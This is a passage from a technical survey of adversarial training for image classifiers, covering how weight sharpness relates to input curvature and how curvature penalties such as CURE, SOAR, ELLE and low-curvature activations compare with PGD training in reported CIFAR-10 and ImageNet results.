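A change in the model's confidence moves input curvature and sharpness in the weights in the same direction. But the margin's sensitivity to the image, $\|\nabla_x m\|$, can change independently of its sensitivity to the weights, $\|\nabla_w m\|$.

Suppose adversarial training lowers $p$ from 0.999 to 0.8 and makes the margin 100 times less sensitive to the image. The common factor rises from 0.001 to 0.16. Input curvature still falls by a factor of about 62, because it depends on the square of the sensitivity. If the sensitivity to the weights stays the same, the weight term rises by a factor of 160. The min-max objective directly rewards low sensitivity to the image, but not to the weights.

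### The mixed derivatives

The adversarial loss creates a further link, because its value at given weights depends on how the loss changes with the image. Let $M$ be the matrix of mixed second derivatives of the loss, with a row for each pixel value and a column for each weight. Each entry of $M$ is the rate at which one component of the input gradient $g$ changes with one weight.

Xu and Zhang show how $M$ enters the weight Hessian. They assume that the loss is linear in the image across the perturbation budget. For attacks with a limited Euclidean length, the derivation has three steps:

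1. Under this assumption, the adversarial loss is $\ell + \epsilon\|g\|_2$, the clean loss plus a gradient penalty.
2. The derivative of $\|g\|_2$ with respect to the weights is $M^\top g / \|g\|$.
3. Differentiating again gives the weight Hessian of the adversarial loss:

$$\nabla_w^2 \ell \;+\; \frac{\epsilon}{\|g\|}\,M^\top M \;-\; \frac{\epsilon}{\|g\|^3}\,M^\top g\, g^\top M \;+\; \epsilon \sum_i \frac{g_i}{\|g\|}\,\nabla_w^2 g_i$$

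The $M^\top M$ term is positive semi-definite, so it never adds negative curvature. In a weight direction $v$, it adds curvature $\epsilon\|Mv\|^2/\|g\|$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\|Mv\| = 1$, shrinking the input gradient $g$ from length 1 to 0.1 raises this curvature from 0.1 to 1. Adversarial training shrinks the input gradient, so it can make the loss sharper in the weights while making it less steep around the images.

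Xu and Zhang treat the last two terms as negligible and conclude that a low adversarial loss requires large eigenvalues. However, the subtracted term can cancel the positive one. These two terms sum to $\epsilon/\|g\|$ times the squared length of the part of $Mv$ perpendicular to $g$, so their sum is nonzero only when the gradient's direction changes.

For example, a model with one weight $w$ might have an input gradient of $(1, w)$. At $w = 0$, changing the weight rotates the gradient. The gradient's length is $\sqrt{1+w^2}$, which has a second derivative of 1 there, equal to the positive term. If the input gradient is $(w, 0)$ instead, the positive term at $w = 1$ is also 1. But the length is $w$, which has a second derivative of 0, because the subtracted term cancels the positive term.

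This cancellation affects Xu and Zhang's argument for why the eigenvalues grow. Near a good fit, they approximate $M$ by a product of the output's gradients with respect to the input and the weights, and argue that these gradients become more aligned across training images. In a network with a single output, that product only changes the length of $g$, so its contribution cancels. With many classes, it cancels only partly. The derivation shows how adversarial training could increase sharpness, but doesn't prove that it must.

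Most experiments use box-shaped budgets, which change the result again. The penalty is then $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, the sum of $\epsilon|g_i|$ over the entries of the gradient. The absolute value is linear on either side of zero, so the positive term disappears unless some entry is exactly zero. Xu and Zhang keep the term only for those entries. But where an entry is zero, the loss generally has a kink, and its second derivative is not finite.

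### Kinks in the adversarial loss

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, bound the size of these kinks. Suppose that the weight gradient of the ordinary loss changes by at most $L_{ww}$ per unit of distance in the weights, and by at most $L_{wx}$ per unit of distance in the image. For the adversarial loss $F$, they prove that

$$\|\nabla F(w_1) - \nabla F(w_2)\| \le L_{ww}\,\|w_1 - w_2\| + 2\epsilon L_{wx}$$

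The last term doesn't shrink as the two sets of weights approach each other. If a tiny change in the weights moves the worst perturbation to the opposite side of the budget, a distance of up to $2\epsilon$, the training gradient can jump. The constant $L_{wx}$ bounds the size of the mixed derivatives, so the size of these derivatives governs both the kinks and Xu and Zhang's smooth term.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with one weight $\theta$, the input $x = 1$ and the loss $\ln(1 + e^{\theta x})$. The worst input is $1 + \epsilon$ when $\theta$ is positive and $1 - \epsilon$ when it is negative, so the slope of the adversarial loss jumps from $(1-\epsilon)/2$ to $(1+\epsilon)/2$ at $\theta = 0$. The jump is from 0.2 to 0.8 for $\epsilon = 0.6$, and from $-0.1$ to 1.1 for $\epsilon = 1.2$. In the second case the slope changes sign, so the minimum is at $\theta = 0$, where the model ignores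 its input. Liu and colleagues prove that zero weights are optimal for any linear classifier once $\epsilon$ is large enough.

They also tested the connection in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the weights a short distance both ways along a single direction and compared the perturbations PGD found at the two end points. Along a random direction, the perturbations were very similar and the robust error hardly changed. Along the leading eigenvector of the weight Hessian, the perturbations were much less similar and the robust error rose sharply.

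The sharpest directions in the weights are thus directions in which the attack changes quickly. The loss need not be strongly curved in the image for this to happen, because mixed derivatives in the weights and the image can be large even when input curvature is zero. For example, the loss $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has no input curvature, but its worst perturbation flips whenever a weight changes sign.

### What fixed attacks leave out

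Liu and colleagues, Xu and Zhang, and Feng and Paudice all hold the adversarial examples fixed when they compute sharpness. A simple argument shows in which direction this changes the result. Let $\delta^*$ be the worst perturbation at the current weights $w$. At other weights $w'$, the worst perturbation is at least as damaging as $\delta^*$, so

$$F(w') \ge \ell(w', \delta^*)$$

with equality at $w' = w$. The true adversarial loss touches the fixed-attack loss at the current weights and never falls below it. It must therefore curve upwards at least as strongly in every direction. If the attack is exact and both Hessians exist, the measured sharpness is a lower limit on the sharpness of the min-max objective.

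In the one-weight example with $\epsilon = 0.6$, the fixed-attack loss has a second derivative of 0.64 just to the right of $\theta = 0$. But if the attack can adapt to $\theta$, the slope changes by 0.6 over a step of 0.01 across zero, or about 60 per unit of $\theta$. The fixed-attack Hessian misses this jump, just as the pointwise input Hessian of a ReLU network misses the kinks that an attack crosses.

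Fixing the attacks also removes the positive term that Xu and Zhang derived. If $\delta$ is constant, the linear loss $\ell + \delta^\top g$ has the weight Hessian

$$\nabla_w^2 \ell + \sum_i \delta_i \nabla_w^2 g_i$$

The extra sum corresponds to the last term of their expansion, which they dropped, and the matrix $M^\top M$ is absent. Their measurements therefore can't confirm their explanation of the high eigenvalues. The confidence factor could explain them more simply, because they measure standard training on clean images, which a network can fit with near-certainty, and adversarial training on attacked images, where it remains less confident.

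### Larger budgets and more robust networks

In 2020, Liu and colleagues estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the weight Hessian for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different budgets. Larger budgets gave larger eigenvalues, even after they divided the eigenvalues by the average adversarial loss at random weights to correct for differences in scale. Xu and Zhang found the same trend with ten-step training at budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255.

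Liu and colleagues also recorded the norm of the weight gradient over the last 2,000 updates. It was almost zero after standard training but well above zero after adversarial training, and it increased with the budget. They interpret this as the weights bouncing around near the end of training, as expected on a surface with many kinks.

These comparisons use a different loss for each network, because they attack each network at its own training budget. A network trained at 12/255 is tested on harder images than one trained at 2/255, and lower confidence on those images could by itself raise the eigenvalues. Measuring every network at the same budget would show how much of the trend comes from differences in the trained weights.

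Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) compared variants of adversarial training in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* and found that the more robust variants lay in flatter minima of the robust loss. A larger budget still makes the training problem harder and its minima sharper, but among methods that address the same problem, flatter minima can go with better robustness on new images. The finding is a correlation, and the methods differ in more than flatness.

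### Sharpness and robust overfitting

Xu and Zhang use sharpness to explain robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training. They start from a PAC-Bayesian bound, which limits the average test loss of a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution. They use a Gaussian distribution to model how the weights fluctuate during stochastic gradient descent.

The bound contains the sum $\tfrac12\sum_i \lambda_i\sigma_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in the $i$th eigenvector direction of the weight Hessian and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the weights in that direction. Once the fluctuations have settled,

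$$\lambda_i\sigma_i^2 = \frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{\gamma_i}{2 - \eta\lambda_i/(1+\kappa)}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\kappa$ is the momentum (the fraction of the previous update that carries over) and $\gamma_i$ is the variance of the batch gradients in that direction. The fluctuations can settle only if every eigenvalue is below $2(1+\kappa)/\eta$. With their momentum of 0.9, this limit is 38 at the initial learning rate of 0.1 and 380 after the first cut to 0.01.

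According to their account, robust overfitting then develops as follows:

1. At the high learning rate, the stability limit keeps the eigenvalues small.
2. At epoch 100, the cut in the learning rate shrinks the cloud of weights, and the robust test error drops.
3. Training moves into sharper regions that were unstable before. Between epochs 100 and 150, the top eigenvalues rise by a factor of 4 and the gradient variances by a factor of 2.
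4. The sum in the bound grows again, and the robust test error rises with it.

The timing fits, but in this formula the gradient noise matters more than the sharpness. Suppose the leading eigenvalue is 20 and the gradient variance is 1 when the learning rate drops. The product $\lambda\sigma^2$ falls from 1.06 to 0.053. If the eigenvalue then quadruples and the variance doubles, the product rises to 0.127. Doubling the gradient variance alone would double the product, while quadrupling the eigenvalue alone would raise it by only 20%, because a sharper direction also confines the weights more tightly. The final value is about an eighth of the value before the learning rate dropped, so the product doesn't predict the level of the test error, even if it moves in the right direction.

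Xu and Zhang's experiments with batch size are another difficulty for the account. Larger batches reduced the gradient variance by orders of magnitude and left the eigenvalues about the same. This should have made the sum smaller and the overfitting milder, but the late decline in robust test performance was stronger. Xu and Zhang attribute this to a different term in the bound, which grows when the spread of the weights becomes too small. The account can therefore explain both results only if a different term is responsible for the overfitting in each case.

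Another comparison in the same paper uses adversarial weight perturbation, which trains a network to keep its adversarial loss low even when its weights are shifted in a direction that raises that loss. This kept both the eigenvalues and the gradient variances lower and improved robust generalisation. The training loss was also higher, so the network may overfit less partly because it fits the attacked images less closely.

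### Sharpness at a constant step size

A constant step size removes the effect of learning-rate cuts. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on the loss $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$ multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each update, so the weight moves away from the minimum if $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$. In standard training on the full dataset, the sharpness of a neural network typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, a behaviour known as the edge of stability. For a step size of 0.005, $2/\eta$ is 400.

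Feng and Paudice tested whether adversarial training behaves the same way. They trained four kinds of network (fully connected, convolutional, residual and transformer) on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes. They used squared error as the loss, computed each weight update from all the images, and generated attacks with FGSM at budgets of 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255.

Under standard training, the sharpness rose and then oscillated around $2/\eta$, except in the fully connected network at a step size of 0.005. Under adversarial training, it also rose, but then oscillated with a downward trend and fell well below $2/\eta$. The adversarial loss began to oscillate at about the same time but kept decreasing over longer periods. Feng and Paudice saw the same two stages when they used PGD attacks, when they limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and when they trained on SVHN.

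One possible cause of the decline in sharpness is that the attacked images change at every update, so the network never trains on the same loss twice. But when a convolutional network was trained on images with small random perturbations that also changed at every update, its sharpness behaved as in standard training. The decline therefore depends on the perturbations being adversarial.

They also prove that sharpness falls in a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, which predicts $b(a + z)$ for an input $z$. The model trains on a single example with input 0 and target 0, and its loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. In standard training, any weights with $ab = 0$ fit the example perfectly. From the starting points they consider, gradient descent ends at $a = 0$ with $b^2$ just below $2/\eta$, and the sharpness there is $b^2$.

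An attack that can shift the input by up to $c$ raises the error to $|b|(|a| + c)$, which is zero only if $b$ is zero. Adversarial training therefore keeps shrinking $b$ even after the model fits the clean example. Feng and Paudice prove that the final $|a|$ is at most of order $\sqrt\eta$ and the final sharpness is at most of order $\eta + c^2$. For $\eta = 0.01$ and $c = 0.1$, standard training ends at a sharpness near 200, while adversarial training ends at a sharpness of 0.04 if $|a|$ ends at 0.1. The proof requires small step sizes and assumes training never lands exactly on a kink.

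In this model, the input curvature near a perfect fit is $b^2$. Standard training leaves both input curvature and sharpness near $2/\eta$, and adversarial training makes both small, so they go together here. But the point $a = 10$, $b = 0$ also minimises the adversarial loss, with zero input curvature and sharpness above 100. Adversarial training avoids this minimum only because of the path gradient descent takes.

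Feng and Paudice find that adversarial training ends with lower sharpness than standard training, whereas Xu and Zhang find the reverse. Much of the difference may come from the standard-training baseline. With cross-entropy loss, the Hessian shrinks as a network becomes confident, and in Xu and Zhang's standard run the leading eigenvalues dropped almost to zero at the lowest learning rate. Squared error has no factor that shrinks with confidence, so the sharpness of standard training can remain near $2/\eta$. The studies also differ in budget, batch size and learning-rate schedule.

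Because the measured sharpness leaves out how the attack changes with the weights, the true adversarial loss may become unstable while the measured value is still below $2/\eta$. This could help explain why the sharpness declines, but nobody has shown that it does. One could test this by moving the weights a short distance along the leading eigenvector, attacking the images again and measuring the change in the weight gradient.

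### From flat weights to flat inputs

A bound on input curvature does follow from low sharpness if the first layer of the network is fully connected. Let $W$ be the weight matrix of that layer, and let $\Phi$ be the Hessian of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs $Wx$, before any nonlinearity. By the chain rule, the input Hessian is $W^\top \Phi W$. For a single image, the part of the weight Hessian that belongs to $W$ has the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}(\Phi)\,\|x\|^2$, assuming that $\Phi$ has a positive eigenvalue. The sharpness of the whole network is at least that large, so

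$$\text{largest input eigenvalue} \;\le\; \frac{\|W\|^2}{\|x\|^2} \times \text{sharpness}$$

In the opening section's one-weight example, where $w = 10$ and $x = 0.1$, the ratio is 10,000. A sharpness of 0.01 therefore allows an input curvature of 100, which is the actual value in the example. So we can draw conclusions about input curvature from low sharpness only if we also know the size of the first-layer weights and of the image.

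The bound is also much weaker for a whole dataset. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian averaged over all images, and one strongly curved image among 50,000 may hardly affect it. If the loss has no negative curvature in the layer's outputs for any image, the bound for a single image is 50,000 times looser. The bound does not apply directly to convolutional layers, because they reuse the same weights across the image.

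High sharpness, by contrast, does not imply high input curvature. Take the model $f(x) = abx$ with squared error, the input $x = 1$ and the target 1. With $a = b = 1$, the sharpness is 2. With $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, it is about 100. Both choices give the same function and an input curvature of 1. The layers of a ReLU network can be rescaled in the same way, and Liu and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt that sharp minima necessarily generalise badly.

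### Learning rates and flat regions of error

The bound suggests that the learning rate could influence input curvature. Raising the learning rate $\eta$ from 0.005 to 0.02 lowers the stability level $2/\eta$ from 400 to 100, which also lowers the input curvature that the bound allows. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* proposes such an effect, and the opening section covers the paper's argument and its limits.

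The bound alone does not establish that high input curvature and sharp minima go together. If the norm of $W$ doubles while the sharpness falls by a factor of four, the bound allows the same input curvature as before. The learning rate alone also doesn't determine sharpness. It sets a stability level that caps sharpness, but in Feng and Paudice's adversarial runs, sharpness fell far below that level. For PGD training, the effect of the learning rate on input curvature has to be measured directly, preferably in networks with the same adversarial training loss.

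Even low curvature at the training images does not guarantee robustness across the whole perturbation budget. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) show in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that flatness in the weights gives local but not global robustness. They find that adversarial examples often lie in flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.999 to 0.001. The confidence factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.001 at both the clean image and the adversarial example, but reaches 0.25 between them. In a two-class ReLU network with constant sensitivity to the image, the input curvature is therefore equally low at both points and about 250 times higher where the prediction changes. The corresponding term in the weight Hessian follows the same pattern if the sensitivity to the weights is constant.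 Ruling out such an attack requires knowing how the loss behaves along the whole path between the two images.

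## What happens to accuracy and robustness when curvature is lowered on purpose?

Penalizing curvature can make a network fairly robust even if it never trains on attacked images, and can replace most of the attack steps in adversarial training. But compared with well-run PGD training, it either improves robustness slightly or reduces it, and lower curvature seems to account for only part of any gain.

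### CURE as an algorithm

The natural target for a curvature penalty such as CURE, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian $H$. It equals the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ over random Gaussian vectors $z$, but a good estimate needs many such vectors, and each one costs a backward pass. Since only a few eigenvalues are large, and the gradient points roughly towards the direction of the largest, CURE uses one well-chosen direction per image:

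1. Compute the input gradient $g$ at the clean image $x$.
2. Set $z = \mathrm{sign}(g)/\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2$, the FGSM direction scaled to length 1.
3. Compute the gradient again at $x + hz$, a short distance $h$ away.
4. Update the weights to reduce

$$\ell(x) + \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_x \ell(x+hz) - \nabla_x \ell(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The network never trains on an attacked image. The second gradient serves only to measure how much the slope changes.

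The two-pixel loss of the opening section, with slopes $(3,4)$ and curvatures 8 and $-6$, shows how CURE differs from adversarial training. If $x+hz$ is the corner $(0.1, 0.1)$, the gradient changes by $(0.8, -0.6)$, and the squared length of this change is 1. If training could adjust slopes and curvatures directly, a gradient step of size 1 on the CURE objective with $\gamma = 4$ would flatten the loss in both directions, shrinking the curvatures to 7.36 and $-5.52$, and leave the slopes unchanged. The same step on the adversarial loss at that corner would mostly lower the slopes, to $(2.9, 3.9)$. The curvatures would become 7.995 and $-6.005$, so the downward bend would be slightly stronger.

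Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned standard-trained networks with CURE for 20 epochs. Computing the penalty takes two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong attack. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD.

| Training | Clean, ResNet-18 | Clean, Wide ResNet | Robust, ResNet-18 | Robust, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
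| Standard | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| PGD | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

The rise from zero to about 40% is good evidence that flattening the loss helps. CURE still trails PGD training by 4 to 7 points, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute either to effects beyond second order or to poorly tuned settings.

The step length $h$ needs care because its effect depends on the pixel scale. The reported setting is $h = 1.5$ with pixel values from 0 to 255, which moves each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by only 0.027, about 1/300 of the budget. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same $h$ would move each value by 6.9/255, almost the whole budget. The longer step would detect many more of the kinks that an attack crosses.

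### CURE under stronger attacks

A penalty on gradients might only mask them, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked the wide network with 100 PGD steps and with SPSA, which estimates gradients from loss values alone. Accuracy was 41.1% under the longer PGD attack and 44.5% under SPSA, so neither test showed signs of serious masking.

In 2019, Qin and colleagues tested the published CURE network with their multi-targeted attack. Its accuracy under attack was 37.57%, compared with 44.54% for the published PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. When they trained both methods themselves, using a smooth activation function and a better learning-rate schedule, the gap narrowed, with CURE at 45.43% and PGD training at 48.79%. Switching from a 20-step attack to the multi-targeted one lowered the accuracy of their CURE network by 3.1 points and that of their PGD-trained network by 8.0.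 CURE's robustness was therefore mostly real, and weak attacks had inflated the measured robustness of PGD training more than that of CURE.

Reproducing CURE has proved difficult, however. Ma and colleagues could not match the reported results with either a published implementation or their own.

### The local linearity penalty

Qin and colleagues penalise the local linearity error $\gamma(\epsilon, x)$, the largest gap in the box between the loss and its first-order prediction. Their full objective also contains a slope term:

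$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x) + \mu\,\big|\delta^{*\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|$$

Here $\delta^*$ is the perturbation at which the linear prediction is most wrong, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the two terms. Training still needs an inner search, but for the largest error in the linear prediction instead of the largest loss.

On CIFAR-10, training with the penalty gave 2.3 points higher accuracy than PGD training under the multi-targeted attack, and clean accuracy was also higher, at 86.83% against 85.11%. The improvement on ImageNet was larger. At a budget of 4/255, a network trained with the penalty and two search steps had 72.7% clean accuracy and 47.0% accuracy under the untargeted attack, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for PGD training with 30 steps. Training on 128 specialised processor cores took 7 hours with the penalty and 36 hours with PGD.

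The ImageNet figures come from only 1,000 test images, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but the penalised network's 7.3-point lead is too large to be sampling noise. That lead disappeared at a budget of 16/255, where the penalised network had a robust accuracy of 6.1%, against 6.3% for a published PGD-trained network, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

Ma and colleagues did not manage to reproduce these results either, and they cite another team with the same difficulty.

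### SOAR and the limits of PGD tests

Second-order adversarial regularisation (SOAR), which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises slope and curvature together. They start from the second-order expansion of the loss and enclose the box of allowed perturbations in a ball, because maximising a quadratic over a box is computationally intractable in general. The resulting objective is

$$\ell(x') + \frac{d\epsilon^2 + 1}{2}\,\left\| \begin{bmatrix} H & g \\ g^\top & 1 \end{bmatrix} z \right\|_2$$

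where $d$ is the number of pixel values, $z$ is a random Gaussian vector with $d+1$ entries, and $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian at $x'$. The point $x'$ is the image after a single-step attack with half the budget, and the penalty uses the other half. A finite difference between two gradients replaces the product with $H$.

The enclosing ball is much larger than the box. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its radius is 1.74, the distance from the image to a corner of the box. At the end of training, Ma and colleagues found an average loss of 7.0 when they attacked within the box and 20.2 when they attacked within the ball. Their proof that the penalty is an upper bound also has a gap, because it treats the average length of the product with $z$ as equal to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues. The average can be smaller, and is 0.8 times the norm for a matrix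 with a single nonzero eigenvalue.

The next table compares SOAR with ten-step PGD training on a ResNet-10 at 8/255. The last two attacks are from AutoAttack. One follows gradients of the differences between class scores and tries several wrong classes. The other, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

| Test | SOAR | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.95% | 80.64% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.06% | 42.86% |
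| SimBA (no gradients) | 68.57% | 47.27% |
| Targeted, on score differences | 18.25% | 38.99% |
| Square Attack | 35.94% | 47.84% |

SOAR leads by 13 points under PGD but trails by 21 under the targeted attack. SimBA, a gradient-free attack, also gave the wrong ranking, so passing one gradient-free test does not rule out gradient masking.

Overconfidence may explain much of this failure. The SOAR network gave its top class an average probability of 97.7% on clean images, compared with 70.3% for the PGD-trained network. High confidence shrinks both the slope and the curvature of the loss, so a network can reduce the penalty by becoming overconfident. This also leaves a cross-entropy attack without useful gradients, a problem that an attack on score differences avoids. Ma and colleagues suggest partial gradient masking, overfitting to cross-entropy attacks and a poor second-order approximation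 at large budgets as possible explanations.

### Making single-step training reliable

Other penalties keep the attack but reduce it to one step. Huang and colleagues add the gradient change along the FGSM step to the FGSM training loss. With $s = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(x))$, they minimise

$$\ell(x+\epsilon s) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x\ell(x+\epsilon s) - \nabla_x\ell(x)\big\|_2$$

Training a ResNet-18 for 50 epochs with the penalty took 106 minutes, compared with 214 for PGD training with 20 steps. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 78.9% with the penalty and 74.6% with PGD training, while accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 45.8% and 44.4%, respectively. The penalty lowered the gradient change from 0.487 to 0.324. It also improved robust accuracy by 0.6 to 3.7 points in all six architectures tested.

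Huang and colleagues tested with PGD, DeepFool and another minimum-distance attack, but not with AutoAttack, so SOAR's collapse is a reason to be cautious about their results. Their PGD baseline was also weak. *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports 79.11% clean accuracy and 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack for a similar 18-layer network trained with ten-step PGD. Both figures are higher than those for Huang and colleagues' penalised network, which was tested against weaker attacks.

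All the penalties so far contain an input gradient. To train on them, one has to differentiate that gradient with respect to the weights, a computation known as double backpropagation, which roughly triples the time per epoch compared with plain FGSM. Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid this with a method called ELLE, whose penalty uses only loss values:

1. Make an ordinary FGSM example.
2. Draw two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ in the box, and a random point $x_c = (1-\alpha)x_a + \alpha x_b$ on the line between them.
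3. Compute $E = \big(\ell(x_c) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a) - \alpha\,\ell(x_b)\big)^2$.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the FGSM example plus $\lambda E$.

In the two-pixel example, the loss is 0.74 at $x_a = (-0.1, 0)$, 1.34 at $x_b = (0.1, 0)$, and 1 at their midpoint. The endpoint losses average 1.04, which is 0.04 above the midpoint loss, so $E = 0.04^2 = 0.0016$. Along the diagonal from $(-0.1,-0.1)$ to $(0.1,0.1)$, the gap is only 0.01 because the upward and downward bends nearly cancel. The slope doesn't affect either gap, so the penalty responds only to curvature, and the FGSM example keeps the slope down.

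A variant, ELLE-A, applies the penalty only when the loss seems to be becoming less linear. It sets $\lambda$ to its maximum whenever $E$ is more than two standard deviations above its past average, and otherwise lets $\lambda$ decay.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at two perturbation budgets, using the same 30-epoch schedule. Total training time was 5.1 minutes for plain FGSM, 6.3 for ELLE and 15.9 for the gradient-alignment penalty. ELLE needs more memory because it evaluates three extra points per image.

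| Training | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Clean, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.95% | 79.11% | 24.77% | 59.64% |
| Alignment penalty | 44.66% | 80.50% | 17.46% | 44.35% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 79.81% | 18.03% | 59.21% |
| CURE | 43.60% | 77.74% | 18.25% | 52.49% |
| ELLE | 42.78% | 80.13% | 18.28% | 59.73% |
| Linearity penalty, simplified | 42.18% | 75.02% | 16.92% | 42.81% |

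Plain FGSM training scored 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Every penalty prevented that collapse and recovered at least 90% of the robust accuracy of PGD training. At 16/255, the penalties recovered only 68% to 74%. When the loss is nearly linear, training with one step gives most of the robustness of training with ten, but the remaining steps add more as the perturbation budget grows.

The table gives useful AutoAttack results for CURE but little evidence about Qin and colleagues' method, because Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested a simplified version of it. To save time, they measured the linearity error at a random point in the box instead of searching for the largest error, and they left out the slope term.

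Lower curvature did not prevent robust overfitting in these experiments either. On a 200-epoch schedule, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that ELLE-A ended with lower robust accuracy than ELLE, which they attribute to robust overfitting. ELLE prevented catastrophic overfitting throughout. With a wide network at ε = 26/255, it kept 14.25% accuracy under PGD, while N-FGSM, which relies on added noise, fell to zero. At ε = 8/255, where N-FGSM remained stable, ELLE had lower robust accuracy, at 39.41% against 41.86%.

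### Changing the activation function

Curvature can also be lowered by changing the network's activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The second derivative of this function appears directly in the Hessian of the class scores. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks with several activation functions, using ten-step PGD at 8/255 for 200 epochs. Functions with a larger maximum second derivative produced larger eigenvalues of the input Hessian.

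The clearest test used the activation functions $f(x) = x\,\sigma(\beta x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is adjustable. The second derivative peaks at $\beta/2$, at $x = 0$, and the function approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at the end of training, with test accuracy measured under 20-step PGD with five restarts.

| $\beta$ | Largest second derivative | Robust, training | Robust, test | Clean, test |
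|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00% | 45.24% | 73.57% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 80.55% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.65% | 49.60% | 83.39% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.00% | 49.92% | 84.48% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.20% | 50.63% | 83.57% |
| ReLU | not defined | 82.46% | 49.25% | 83.73% |

As curvature increases, robust test accuracy rises, and the gap between robust training and test accuracy grows from 2 points to 39. Singla and colleagues conclude that low curvature reduces overfitting, but the low-curvature networks have a small gap mainly because they fit the training images less well, and on CIFAR-10 this makes them worse on test images.

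Low curvature reduces robust overfitting, the fall in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the final one. On CIFAR-10, the fall was 1.8 points with ReLU and 0.5 points with $\beta = 1$, but ReLU had a higher peak (51.06% against 49.41%) and still finished slightly ahead. On CIFAR-100, where overfitting is more severe, ReLU fell from 25.91% to 18.81%, while $\beta = 1$ fell only from 25.82% to 24.29% and also ended with slightly higher clean accuracy. Low-curvature activations are therefore most useful when a long training run would otherwise overfit badly, and early stopping removes most of their advantage.

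The effect does not require a smooth activation function. Singla and colleagues got the same pattern with leaky ReLU, which has slope 1 for positive inputs and slope $k$ for negative ones. They treat $|1-k|$ as an approximate curvature. The training-test gap shrank from 38 points at $k = -0.2$ to 4 points at $k = 0.5$, but robust test accuracy was highest at $k = 0.3$, where it reached 49.62%.

Useful curvature must have a lower limit. The activation is $x/2$ at $\beta = 0$ and $x$ at $k = 1$, so the units become linear and the network loses most of its ability to separate the classes. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) likewise finds that both too little and too much activation curvature hurt robustness.

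### Is it the curvature, the slope or the attack?

Most of these interventions change several things at once. CURE drops the attack, ELLE adds random points to it, and SOAR penalises slope along with curvature. A few comparisons hold some of these factors fixed.

The most informative experiment is an ablation by Qin and colleagues, who trained networks with the linearity term but without the slope term. The table compares their results with those of PGD training.

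| Training | CIFAR-10, multi-targeted | ImageNet, untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.79% | 39.70% |
| Linearity term only | 49.38% | 41.30% |
| Linearity and slope terms | 51.13% | 47.00% |

Penalising nonlinearity alone can match PGD training, but on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet about three-quarters of the lead over PGD training appears only when a direct penalty on the slope is added. Without the slope penalty, the lead is 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on ImageNet, which could be chance if each figure comes from a single network.

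This does not mean that the linearity term leaves the slope unchanged. Qin and colleagues prove that, for cross-entropy loss and a perturbation $\delta$ in the box,

$$\big|\delta^\top \nabla_x\ell(x)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\,\big(\gamma(\epsilon,x) + e\big)}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $e$ is the error of a local quadratic approximation. If $e$ is negligible and $p_y$ is 0.8, a linearity error of 0.1 limits the slope's contribution to 0.5, and an error of 0.01 limits it to 0.16. In a two-class ReLU network, for example, slope and curvature both depend on the margin's sensitivity to the image, so training can hardly reduce one without the other. CURE's success therefore can't be credited to curvature alone, even though its formula contains no slope term.

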